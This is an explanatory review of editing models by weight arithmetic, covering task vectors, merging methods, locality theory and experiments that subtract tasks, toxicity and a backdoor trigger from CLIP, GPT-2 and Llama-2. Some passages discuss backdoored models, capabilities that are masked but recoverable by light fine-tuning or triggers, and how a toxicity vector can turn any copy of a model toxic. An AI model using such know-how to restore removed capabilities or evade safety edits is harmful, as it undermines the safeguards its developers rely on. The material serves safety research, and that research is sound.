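# Editing pre-trained models with weight arithmetic: safety, side effects and ethics

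## What it means to add and subtract model weights

Weight arithmetic changes a trained neural network's behaviour by adding numbers to its weights or subtracting numbers from them. The numbers come from comparing the model's weights before and after some additional training. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the general method. It is attractive for AI safety because it takes little computation. If extra training has strengthened an unwanted behaviour, a developer can subtract the resulting weight changes from the original model, hoping to make the behaviour weaker than it was originally. Adding those changes to the original model strengthens the behaviour instead.

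### Weights, pre-training and fine-tuning

A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence turned into numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. Two networks of the same design differ only in their weights. The open language models that researchers most often combine have between half a billion and 405 billion weights, according to the survey by Song and Zheng (2026), *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*.

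A model's weights are set by training. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines training as the search for weights that minimise the error on a particular, finite dataset. In each small step of the search, the training program runs some examples through the network, measures the error, and calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce it. The list of these directions is called the gradient, and the program shifts all the weights accordingly.

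Pre-training is the first and by far the largest round of training. For a language model, it consists mainly of predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, and it produces a model with broad but unspecialised abilities. Fine-tuning starts from those pre-trained weights and repeats the procedure on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as medical questions, polite conversations or abusive comments. The fine-tuned model usually has the same number of weights in the same arrangement, and most of them have changed only a little.

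### The task vector and the edit

Since the arrangement has not changed, one version can be subtracted from the other, position by position. The result is the task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_start

where θ stands for the full list of a model's weights. To edit a model, one multiplies the task vector by a number λ, the scaling coefficient, and adds the product to the weights:

θ_new = θ + λτ

A positive λ adds τ to the weights, and a negative λ subtracts it. Ilharco and colleagues instead keep λ positive and flip the sign of τ, which is equivalent. Some papers write α for λ. A model with three weights is enough to show the whole procedure.

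| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1.4 | −0.5 | 1.7 |
| Task vector τ | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Start plus half of τ | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1.85 |
| Start minus half of τ | 0.8 | −0.5 | 2.15 |

Fine-tuning raised the first weight, left the second alone and lowered the third. Adding half the vector gives a model midway between the two versions, and adding all of it gives back the fine-tuned model exactly. Subtraction gives the weights (0.8, −0.5, 2.15), which lie on the same straight line but on the opposite side of the starting point from the fine-tuned model. No training run has produced these weights, and the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a model with them still works.

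The arithmetic also does not determine the size of λ. Researchers usually try a range of values and test each resulting model on held-out data, which are examples not used in fine-tuning. When Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a task from an image classifier, they tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They kept the largest value that preserved at least 95% of the model's original accuracy on a control task, which the edit was not meant to affect. For language models, they allowed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, to rise by at most half a point. Testing each value takes one addition and one evaluation, with no new training.

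If the experimenter uses this rule to pick λ so that the control loses little, a small loss on the control largely reflects that choice. The informative number is how far the target behaviour fell while the control stayed within the allowed loss. The rule sets no limit on losses in behaviours that nobody measured.

### Subtraction, addition and analogy

Subtraction, one of three operations that Ilharco and colleagues described, weakens whatever the fine-tuning taught. To make the language model GPT-2 less toxic, they first made a more toxic copy by fine-tuning it on online comments with high toxicity scores, because examples of the unwanted behaviour supply the direction to move away from. They then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. Anyone who makes such an edit therefore also produces a toxic model and a vector that will turn any copy of the original into that model.

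Adding one or more vectors to a model's weights gives the model what those vectors encode. For example, one might fine-tune one copy of an image model on handwritten digits and another on satellite photographs, then add both resulting vectors to the original to get a single model that handles both. The combined model is the same size as the original and takes no more compute to run.

Developers can use an analogy between tasks when they lack training data for the task they want. If A is to B as C is to D, then the vector for D should be close to C + (B − A). Suppose a developer wants a model that judges whether Yelp reviews are favourable, but has labelled reviews only from Amazon, along with unlabelled text from both sites. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the pre-trained model to predict Amazon text, another to predict Yelp text, and a third to classify Amazon reviews, which gives the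 vectors A, B and C. B − A then represents the difference between the two sites' language, and adding it to C should give a vector for classifying Yelp reviews.

### When the sum makes sense

Adding and subtracting weights requires models with the same architecture, meaning the same layers of the same sizes, so that the weights match up position by position. If fine-tuning adds new weights, such as an extra output layer, the arithmetic can cover only the weights both versions share.

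In practice the models also need a common starting point, because the internal units of a network have no natural order. Swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, reorders the list of weights but leaves what the network computes unchanged. As Song and Zheng explain, the units of two networks trained separately from scratch will therefore be in unrelated orders, so weights at the same position in each list don't correspond. Fine-tuning from a shared pre-trained model preserves the order. Ilharco and colleagues worked only with models that had this common origin, though they noted early attempts to relax this requirement. It is less restrictive than it sounds, because at the time they counted more than 3,000 public models fine-tuned from a single version of the language model BERT.

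### Combining several vectors

Merging means combining several models' weights into one model of the same size. Suppose a second fine-tuning run, from the same three-weight start, gives the task vector (−0.2, 0.6, −0.1). This run lowered the first weight, which the first run had raised. Merging methods differ mainly in how they handle such conflicts, and Song and Zheng describe the common methods.

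Averaging takes the mean of the fine-tuned models' weights at each position, which for two models is the same as adding both task vectors with λ = 0.5. TIES sets the entries of each vector that are smallest in magnitude to zero, finds the sign of the remaining entries' sum at each position, and averages only the entries with that sign. DARE sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p, so that each vector's expected contribution stays the same.

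In the example, averaging moves the first weight by only 0.1, because the two changes partly cancel. If TIES keeps the two largest entries of each vector, it discards the conflicting −0.2 and moves the first weight by the full 0.4 (before any scaling). DARE with p = 0.5 either sets that 0.4 to zero or doubles it to 0.8. DARE only drops and rescales entries, so another method must combine the resulting vectors.

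### Other ways of changing a model

The simplest alternative is prompting, which means putting instructions in the model's input. Prompting doesn't change the weights, and its effect lasts only while the instructions remain in the input.

Activation steering intervenes while the model is computing. The operator adds a fixed vector to the activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put steering and weight changes into one formula. If h is the list of numbers entering a layer, W the layer's matrix of weights and b a constant that the layer adds, the output under intervention is

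(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Steering changes only the second bracket, so it shifts every input by the same amount in the same direction. A change to W contributes m₁ΔWh, which depends on the input. The formula also covers LoRA, a popular, efficient form of fine-tuning that leaves W frozen and learns ΔW as the product of two much smaller matrices. A LoRA file is therefore already a weight difference, with no subtraction needed.

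Steering is also temporary, because someone has to apply it each time the model runs, whereas a weight edit is saved in the model file and included in every copy. However, in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) convert steering vectors into permanent weight changes, without the fine-tuned copy that an ordinary task vector requires.

Unlearning by gradient steps also changes the weights, but through more training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called gradient difference, in which every step raises the model's error on a "forget" set while lowering its error on a "retain" set. To subtract a task vector, a developer first trains the model towards the unwanted behaviour in the ordinary way, then subtracts the resulting change in weights in a single calculation. The developer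 can adjust the strength of the subtraction afterwards.

Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" should mean. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose reserving the word for making a model indistinguishable from one retrained without a specified set of examples. Triantafillou and colleagues call that aim "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour that the examples illustrate. Subtracting weights fits the second definition. The abusive comments used to build a toxicity vector need not have been in the original training data, and a successful subtraction is not evidence that it has removed any particular document's influence.

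Methods for editing single facts, of which ROME and MEMIT are the best known, compute a change to selected weights so that the model completes one statement differently, for instance by naming a new head of government. A task vector is much broader, because it encodes everything that changed during a fine-tuning run, including changes the developer did not intend.

### Capability and tendency

An edit can change a model's capabilities or its propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A more exact philosophical account of capability, cited in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), holds that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". For a language model, trying has to mean something an evaluator can bring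 about, such as by a well-chosen prompt or a little further training.

A system can easily have a capability and still perform badly because of a tendency. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender, so its allocations are worse than those it could produce. They also point out that more capability does not hurt performance, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. An investor, for example, can do badly by being too reckless or too cautious. An edit to a tendency therefore has to reach the right level, and it can overshoot. Subtracting too much sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, may produce a model that contradicts users who are right.

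The distinction between tendency and ability matters more for a dangerous skill. When an edited model stops giving instructions for a cyberattack, its tendency has changed, but it may still be able to give them. It may also have stopped producing sensible text of any kind. Xu and colleagues therefore measure inclination towards a concept separately from the ability to give a coherent answer, since damage to either can lower the score on the target behaviour.

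### Masking and erasure

If an edit really has stopped a model's dangerous answers, it may have masked the capability or erased it. Masking suppresses the behaviour, but the weights still contain what is needed to restore it quickly. After erasure, regaining the capability is as hard as learning it for the first time.

A simple example adapted from *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows why outputs alone cannot establish whether training has removed a capability or only hidden it. A network lists the attributes present in an input, and further training stops it from listing attribute B. The network may no longer compute anything about B. Or it may still detect B as well as before, but training has lowered one constant in the last layer so that the signal never reaches the output. The outputs are identical in both cases, but in the second, raising that constant would make the network list B again.

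To judge whether an edit has erased a capability, researchers can compare the edited model with one that never had it. Lee and colleagues call this comparison model an oracle. It is trained on the same data, with everything directly related to the unwanted capability filtered out. In a relearning test, researchers briefly train both models on the unwanted material and compare how fast each learns it. If the edited model learns much faster, the edit hid the capability without erasing it. The result is a matter of degree rather than a yes or no. Training an oracle for a large model is expensive, so many tests do without one.

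Other papers define erasure differently. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as erased once no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, even if light fine-tuning would. Under the stricter definition, such a capability may only be masked. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels: suppression, a weakened but partly recoverable representation, and true removal. It relates these levels to the attacker's access. Suppression may be enough against someone who can only send ordinary requests to a model on a company's servers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain them, so only removal is enough against that person.

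## What theory says about when an edit stays local

An edit is local if it changes its target and nothing else. Subtracting a task vector doesn't ensure this, since most weights take part in processing most inputs. Locality depends on how the task vector relates to the inputs the edit shouldn't affect, and in a very small model one can calculate that relation exactly.

### An edit to a linear model

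Take a model with two weights that multiplies each of two input numbers by its weight and adds the products. Its output on an input x is the dot product θ·x, so subtracting λτ from the weights changes the output by

−λ(τ·x)

Suppose fine-tuning changed only the first weight, giving τ = (1, 0). The output for the input (0, 1) doesn't depend on that weight, so it doesn't change. The output for (0.6, 0.8) depends on both weights and shifts by −0.6λ. The output for (1, 0), an input typical of the target task, shifts by −λ. The shift for (0.6, 0.8) is therefore 60% of the shift for the target input, whatever the value of λ.

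Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove a similar result for unlearning a single example by gradient steps that raise the error on it. In linear regression, these steps move the weights along the forgotten input. Compared with a model retrained without that example, the unlearned model has extra squared error on each other example, in proportion to the square of its overlap with the forgotten one. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the squared overlap is 0.36. When they had a network unlearn the handwritten digit 9, the digits it represented most like a 9 lost the most accuracy.

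A task has many inputs, so its total damage is an average over them. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, calculates it for a network whose internal features stay frozen while a final linear layer changes. If the network has already learned task A fully, a weight change Δ raises its error on A by exactly

½ ΔᵀΣΔ

where the matrix Σ records how strongly task A's inputs use each direction in the space of features. The damage is zero only if Δ avoids every direction that those inputs use. If two tasks share a direction and need different weights along it, no single set of weights serves both perfectly.

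### Weight disentanglement

Most networks are not linear, and their features change during fine-tuning. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, therefore defined locality by a network's outputs. Give each task t its own set of inputs Dₜ, with no overlap between the sets. A network has weight disentanglement for these tasks if, for any scaling coefficients αₜ in the range of interest,

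f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) when x is in Dₜ

and the output equals that of the original model, f(x; θ₀), when x belongs to none of the sets. In words, each vector affects only its own task's inputs. This describes successful task arithmetic without explaining why a network would allow it, but it does give researchers something to measure.

The disentanglement error, ξ(α₁, α₂), measures how local an edit is. For classifiers, it starts with the share of task 1's inputs on which the model edited with α₁τ₁ alone disagrees with the model edited with both vectors. It adds the corresponding share for task 2, where the first model is edited with α₂τ₂ alone. In plain subtraction, α₁ is negative and α₂ is zero. The task 1 share is then zero, because the two models are identical, and ξ is the proportion of task 2's answers that the subtraction changed. This includes changes from one wrong answer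 to another, which an accuracy score would miss.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured ξ for pairs of tasks in CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. The error was very low close to the original weights and rose once both coefficients exceeded 1, which suggests small edits are more selective than large ones. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) has matching results for subtraction, using vectors carried over from one model to another. At half strength, subtraction lowered accuracy by 23.0 percentage points on the target and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two controls. At full strength, the drops were 35.2 points on the target and 4.5 and 6.7 on the controls. Beyond that, accuracy on the target and controls fell together, so the extra strength only damaged the model.

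Disentanglement seems to come from pre-training. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned randomly initialised copies of the smallest CLIP image network, the copies averaged 48.5% on their separate tasks. The model made by adding their task vectors together scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. How pre-training produces disentanglement is still an open question, according to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025).

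The definition suits some safety problems better than others. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave whenever its input contains a hidden trigger, fits well because inputs with the trigger form a separate set. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) found low disentanglement error between triggered and ordinary behaviour in CLIP, and subtracting the trigger vector removed the triggered behaviour with little harm to ordinary behaviour. The check is not fully independent, because they had already scaled the trigger vector so that subtracting it worked, and they defined the "ordinary" vector as whatever remained after the subtraction.

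Weight disentanglement doesn't describe the goal of editing a trait such as sycophancy. Almost any conversation can bring out sycophancy, so there is no separate set of sycophantic inputs to which the edit could be confined. The edit has to change how the model responds to ordinary inputs while preserving everything else about those responses.

### Fine-tuning in the linearised model

One early explanation for task arithmetic was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network behaves almost linearly. Just as a short stretch of a curve looks like its tangent line, the network close to its starting weights would look like

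f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ·J(x)

where J(x) lists how fast the output on x changes as each weight changes. This is the linearised, or tangent-space, model. It is linear in the weights but not in the input, and J(x) plays the part that x itself played in the two-weight example.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the near-linearity explanation by inserting ordinary task vectors into the linearised model. If fine-tuning had been nearly linear, accuracy should have changed little, but it dropped markedly on single tasks. When they added eight vectors together, the smallest model's average accuracy was 57.1% in linearised form, against 71.4% for the ordinary network. Near-linearity therefore can't fully explain why task arithmetic works.

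Subtraction, however, worked better in the linearised model, and better still in two of the three model sizes when the researchers fine-tuned in the linearised model from the start. The table gives average accuracy on the target, where lower is better, with λ chosen by Ilharco and colleagues' rule of keeping 95% of control accuracy.

| | ViT-B/32 (smallest) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
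| Before the edit | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary vector, ordinary network | 24.0% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| Ordinary vector, linearised network | 14.8% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Vector trained in linearised network | 10.9% | 11.3% | 7.9% |

Linearisation makes the effect of an edit proportional to λ and removes interactions between vectors, but side effects are still zero only if τ·J(x) is zero on the control's inputs, just as τ·x had to be zero in the small example. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found some evidence of such separation between tasks in CLIP. The functions that the linearised model used to classify satellite photographs were concentrated on those photographs and much weaker on pictures of cars.

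The method also has practical drawbacks. The developer has to plan for it before fine-tuning and then run the linearised network in place of the ordinary one. According to *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the method needs up to twice the memory and two to three times the training time.

### Do orthogonal vectors explain locality?

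Ilharco and colleagues noticed that vectors for different tasks tend to be nearly orthogonal (at right angles), and suggested that this is why they combine with little interference. The usual measure is the cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for orthogonal vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The explanation is appealing because anyone with the vectors can compute their cosine without test data.

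But orthogonal task vectors can still interfere, even in a model with two weights. Suppose the control task has two inputs, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the correct output for both is 0.8. Starting from zero weights, training on this task produces the vector (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the target's vector (1, 0). Subtracting λ(1, 0) shifts the control's two outputs by −0.6λ and +0.6λ. The control's outputs depend on the first weight, even though training on the control task never changed it. The damage depends on how the edit acts on the control's inputs, which the cosine between the two task vectors doesn't measure.

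Liu and colleagues prove that, in the linearised model, edits stay local if different tasks rely on entirely separate internal features. They also prove that this separation would make the corresponding groups of weights orthogonal. On this account, orthogonality results from the separation and does not directly cause locality. They add that complete separation is rare in practice because tasks often share features.

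They nevertheless encouraged orthogonality during fine-tuning by penalising overlap between the columns of each layer's weight change. In the smallest CLIP model, subtraction lowered target accuracy to 18.55% with the penalty and 25.05% without it, while control accuracy was almost the same. The penalty made little difference to vectors trained in the linearised model (11.39% with it, 11.47% without). It also limits the size of the task vectors, so the improvement may be due to their size rather than their angles. The supporting proof assumes that J(x) on a task's inputs points roughly along that task's own vector, which is not true in the two-weight example.

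Evidence from merging is divided on how much the angle between task vectors matters. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews two earlier results. In one, researchers raised the cosine between task vectors while keeping each model's performance fixed, and the merged model collapsed. In the other, the cosine was only weakly related to merging success, because vectors with a small overall cosine can still overlap heavily in the few directions where they act most strongly. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) reports that angles and distances between task vectors add little to predictions of merging success if we already know how similarly the models' gradients respond to data and which subspaces their changes occupy. Work cited in *Unmerge* (2026) traces interference to the inputs that each layer receives, and work cited in *Reading the Gate, Not the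 Interference* (2026) links failed merges to incompatible internal representations rather than conflicting weights.

Most of these results concern adding vectors, and subtraction could behave differently. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested subtraction directly on robot control and found that average cosine did not predict which other skills survived. A low cosine is also weak evidence that an edit will stay local, since even two random directions in a space of a million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.001. A high cosine is a reasonable warning of side effects, but the control tasks still need testing when the cosine is low.

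### Irrelevant, aligned and contradictory tasks

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, prove results for a transformer that is not linearised. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and this one has a single layer and a single attention head. Each input is a collection of tokens, the units a transformer processes, and the model must answer +1 or −1. Each task has one pattern, μ. The right answer is +1 if the input has more copies of μ than of its opposite, −μ, and −1 if it has fewer. Other tokens don't affect the right answer.

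The relation between two tasks is then a single number, ρ = μ₁·μ₂. The tasks are irrelevant to each other if ρ is zero, aligned if it is positive and contradictory if it is negative. Li and colleagues study the model

θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂

where task 1 is the one to keep and task 2 is the target. A negative λ subtracts the target's vector. They ask which values of λ guarantee a low error on task 1 and a high error on task 2.

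- For irrelevant tasks, any λ of zero or below works, although the possible error on task 1 grows in proportion to the size of λ.
- For contradictory tasks, λ must be negative, between a value close to zero and a limit of order 1/ρ².
- For aligned tasks, the guarantee covers only values from zero up to a small positive number, and only if ρ is not too close to 1.

The theorem doesn't cover any actual subtraction for aligned tasks, because fine-tuning strengthens the network's response to a task's pattern. Subtracting τ₂ therefore also weakens the response to μ₁ if μ₁ and μ₂ point in similar directions, and strengthens it if they point in opposite directions. The theorem gives only sufficient conditions, so it doesn't prove that every subtraction must fail for aligned tasks. Adding vectors to learn both tasks works for irrelevant and aligned tasks if λ is at least about 1 − ρ, but the researchers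 found no suitable λ for contradictory tasks.

At λ = 0, the model is the pre-trained model plus τ₁, without τ₂. The theorem therefore applies more directly to keeping task 2 out of a model, or pushing the model further away from it, than to removing a skill the model already has.

### The coloured-digit experiment

Li and colleagues tested the three cases on an image model that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. They coloured the digits red or green. In task 1, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green, so colour predicted the answer well. In task 2, colour was random in the irrelevant case, 90% of odd digits were red in the aligned case, and only 5% were red in the contradictory case. They tried values of λ from −1 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and kept the one with the largest gap in accuracy between the two tasks.

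The last column of the table, calculated from the colour proportions, shows the score someone would get on each task by ignoring the digit's value and answering "odd" whenever the digit was red.

| Relation between tasks | Best λ | Task 1 (keep) | Task 2 (target) | "Red means odd" on tasks 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | −0.6 | 95.02% | 50.34% | 95% and 50% |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.20% | 90.51% | 95% and 90% |
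| Contradictory | −1.0 | 94.21% | 4.97% | 95% and 5% |

For irrelevant tasks, the edit appears to work, since 50.34% on a two-way choice is about what guessing would give. For aligned tasks, the best λ was zero, meaning no subtraction, and the model still scored 90.51% on the target because learning task 1 had also taught it the target task.

The contradictory case has the lowest target score, 4.97% on a two-way choice. Random guessing would score about 50%, and reversing every one of the model's answers would score 95.03%, so the model still contains the information needed for the task. The selection rule favored this inversion because its only criterion was the largest gap.

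All six scores are within one percentage point of the score expected from the "red means odd" rule. All three models were most likely using mainly colour, as task 1 had taught them to. Li and colleagues also report that the target was already unlearned at λ = 0 in the irrelevant and contradictory cases. Much of the apparent forgetting may therefore reflect what task 1 taught the model rather than anything the subtraction removed.

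### A check on a language model

Another experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to removing something a model has learned. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, on the first two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice* together. They also made a task vector for the first Harry Potter book alone, starting from the original Phi-1.5, and subtracted it from the model trained on all three books. They scored the edited model by how much of each book's wording its continuations reproduced.

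At the strongest setting, λ = −1, the score fell by 37.23% for the target book, 34.71% for the second Harry Potter book and 15.13% for *Pride and Prejudice*. The theory predicts this order. The researchers measured similarity to the target book by comparing the outputs of the fine-tuned models, and found 0.498 for the second Harry Potter book and 0.239 for *Pride and Prejudice*. In a repeat of the test with LoRA vectors, the scores fell by 35.53%, 24.11% and 13.83%, in the same order.

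With only two control books, the experiment can't show how damage varies with similarity in general. But the edit had almost the same effect on both Harry Potter books, and it also noticeably harmed the model's performance on a novel by a different author from a different century.

### Limits on other kinds of edit

*How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit for any small change to the weights, however a developer chooses it. The limit therefore bears on whether a better method than subtraction could separate aligned tasks. The analysis compares the gradient of the error on the forget set with that of the error on the retain set. The developer wants a step of limited size that raises the forget error by a required amount without raising the retain error.

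Let q be that required amount, as a fraction of the largest increase a step of the same size could produce. Under their condition, damage to the retain set is then unavoidable exactly when the cosine between the two gradients is greater than √(1 − q²). If the developer requires 60% of the maximum, the threshold is 0.8. A smaller q raises the threshold, so developers can often separate partly aligned tasks slowly, with well-chosen steps.

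Subtraction is more restricted. If fine-tuning consisted of one gradient step on the forget set, the task vector would point directly against the forget gradient, and subtracting it would move the weights along that gradient. To a first approximation, this raises the retain error whenever the cosine between the forget and retain gradients is above zero. At a cosine of 0.5, a developer with retain data could still find a harmless step that meets the 60% target, but subtraction would raise the retain error. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, however, and the result of Chen and colleagues holds only close to the current weights. A larger change to the weights might still remove one skill and keep the other.

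Störk extends the frozen-feature formula to networks of any design by replacing Σ with the curvature of the error averaged along the path of the edit. In an even more general version, the damage to a fully learned task depends only on how far the edit changed the model's outputs on that task's inputs. This version is exact, but applying it requires running the edited model on those inputs, which is the test a developer hoped to avoid. The frozen-feature formula predicts the damage without that test, but in deep networks the correlation between its predictions and the actual damage fell to about 0.4.

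### From the theorems to dangerous skills

Some dangerous skills probably resemble the aligned case. Finding a flaw in a program helps both an attacker and the person who repairs it. If the two uses depend on the same features, subtracting a vector for attacks should either leave much of the attacking skill in place or damage the repairing skill as well. This is an inference from the theory and has not been proved for real language models. The proofs by Li and colleagues cover a model with one layer, two possible answers, one important pattern per task and random starting weights. In their setting the data keep irrelevant tasks apart, whereas a real network depends on pre-training for that separation.

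Experiments on larger models make the inference more plausible. *PreUnlearn* (2026) found that gradient-based unlearning in language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, did less damage to knowledge the further it was from the forgotten material. The damage also depended on which material was forgotten. Under one method, the most harmful of 100 forget sets had 2.15 times the impact of the least harmful.

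The theorem may be too pessimistic about real skills, which can share some features and differ in others, because it gives each task only one pattern. If a developer could isolate the features specific to the dangerous skill, subtracting only those might do less harm, and some methods try to split task vectors this way. A developer might also settle for changing the model's tendency to help attackers, which could be easier to separate from useful work than the skill itself.

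The theorem on unlearning has a further limitation for safety, even where its conditions hold. Under its definition, a target is unlearned when the model's error on it is high, which is also true of a model that reliably gives inverted answers or one in which the skill is only masked. Neither the theorem nor a low disentanglement error establishes that the edit erased anything.

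## Experiments that subtract a task, toxic language or a hidden trigger

Theory can help predict which edits are likely to cause side effects, but measuring those effects in a real network takes experiments. In most experiments on subtraction, researchers build a task vector for the target, subtract it from the model's weights, and compare the model's scores on the target and on one or more controls before and after the edit. Ilharco and colleagues established this design in 2022, and later papers use their method as a baseline.

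### Image tasks and the random-vector control

Ilharco and colleagues subtracted eight image-classification tasks, one at a time, from three sizes of CLIP. The tasks included recognising traffic signs, car models, handwritten digits and types of land in satellite photographs. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, as the control. The table gives accuracy for the largest model, and the target column is averaged over the eight tasks.

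| Edit to the largest CLIP model | Target | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random vector is a control to test whether any change of the same size would have worked. It consists of random numbers, scaled to match the task vector's length in each layer. It lowered target accuracy by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for the task vector, so the direction of the edit matters and not just its size. The matching ImageNet scores are less informative, because the 95% rule for choosing λ pushes both edits towards the same limit, here about 71.7%.

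Gradient ascent, which trains the model to raise its error on the target, removed the target almost completely but ruined the model. The comparison favours subtraction, though, because the researchers tuned the strength of the subtraction but applied gradient ascent at full strength. In an appendix, they moved only part of the way from the original weights to the gradient-ascent weights, which gave a better trade-off between target and control than subtracting the task vector.

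The effect also varied widely between tasks. Subtraction cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.4% to 2.7%, but on scenes such as churches and towers only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Ilharco and colleagues suspected that scenes were hard to remove because ImageNet, the control task, contains similar pictures, so control accuracy would drop early and limit λ. When they repeated the test without the overlapping ImageNet categories, scene accuracy still fell only to 48.1%.

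The amount that fine-tuning had improved a task was a better predictor of how well subtraction would remove it. If a model already does a task well, fine-tuning improves it little, and the resulting vector gives a less clear direction to move away from. Ilharco and colleagues suggest this may be why subtraction removed face recognition less effectively than reading text in images. This limits the method's use in safety work, since a developer may most want to remove behaviours that a model already shows strongly. For those cases, the researchers recommend a vector made by gradient ascent.

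### Toxic language in GPT-2

For language, Ilharco and colleagues subtracted the toxicity vector from GPT-2 and had each edited model write 1,000 short texts. An automatic classifier counted the toxic ones. The control was perplexity on Wikipedia articles. To calculate it, one takes the probability pᵢ that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and computes

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

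over all N tokens. A perplexity of 16.4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16.4 equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

| Edit to GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Toxicity vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

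Subtraction raised perplexity by half a point, the most that the rule for choosing λ allowed. The geometric mean probability that the model assigned to the correct next token fell from about 6.1% to 5.9%. Subtraction reduced toxicity more than fine-tuning on polite comments did, and it preserved fluency better. Gradient ascent has the best toxicity score in the table only because the model could no longer produce coherent text.

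The effect was weaker in smaller models. Subtracting the toxicity vector reduced the share of toxic texts from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small, where a random vector reduced it to 3.2%. Every text began with the same opening, "I don't care if this is controversial". On a separate set of prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, subtraction still reduced toxicity but left a considerable amount.

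GPT-2 Large, from 2019, has 774 million weights, roughly one five-hundredth as many as the largest open models that researchers now merge. It only continues text and was never trained to hold a conversation, follow instructions or refuse requests. Perplexity on Wikipedia is a reasonable check that such a model still works, but it would miss many possible failures in a chat model.

### Splitting a toxicity vector into shared and unique parts

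Plain subtraction did much worse on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion weights. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) argue that a toxicity vector also contains changes unrelated to toxicity, such as those any fine-tuning on text would make. Subtracting the whole vector therefore damages general abilities before it removes much toxicity. They instead compare the toxicity vector with vectors from unrelated fine-tuning runs and subtract only what is unique to it.

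The method compares the two task vectors one layer at a time. In each layer, a task vector is a matrix that can change the layer's output only along certain directions. Suppose the toxicity matrix changes the first and second of three outputs, and a matrix from fine-tuning on physics problems changes the second and third. The second output is then the shared direction. To find shared directions in general, the method builds a projection matrix for each task vector, which keeps the directions the vector affects and sets the rest to zero. Multiplying the two projections gives a matrix with eigenvalue 1 for a shared direction and 0 for a direction that only one vector affects.

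Real vectors rarely line up exactly, so Damirchi and colleagues treat a direction as shared if its eigenvalue is above 0.85. For two vectors, the eigenvalue is the squared cosine of the angle between their closest directions, so directions less than about 23 degrees apart count as shared. They remove the shared part from the toxicity vector, repeat the process with the other fine-tuned models, and subtract what remains from Llama-2-7B.

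They made one toxicity vector from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written hate speech, and another from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings from the internet. The controls were four benchmarks covering school mathematics, mixed reasoning, general knowledge and question answering in several languages.

| Edit to Llama-2-7B | ToxiGen score | RealToxicityPrompts score | Average control accuracy |
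|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9% |
| Whole toxicity vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5% |
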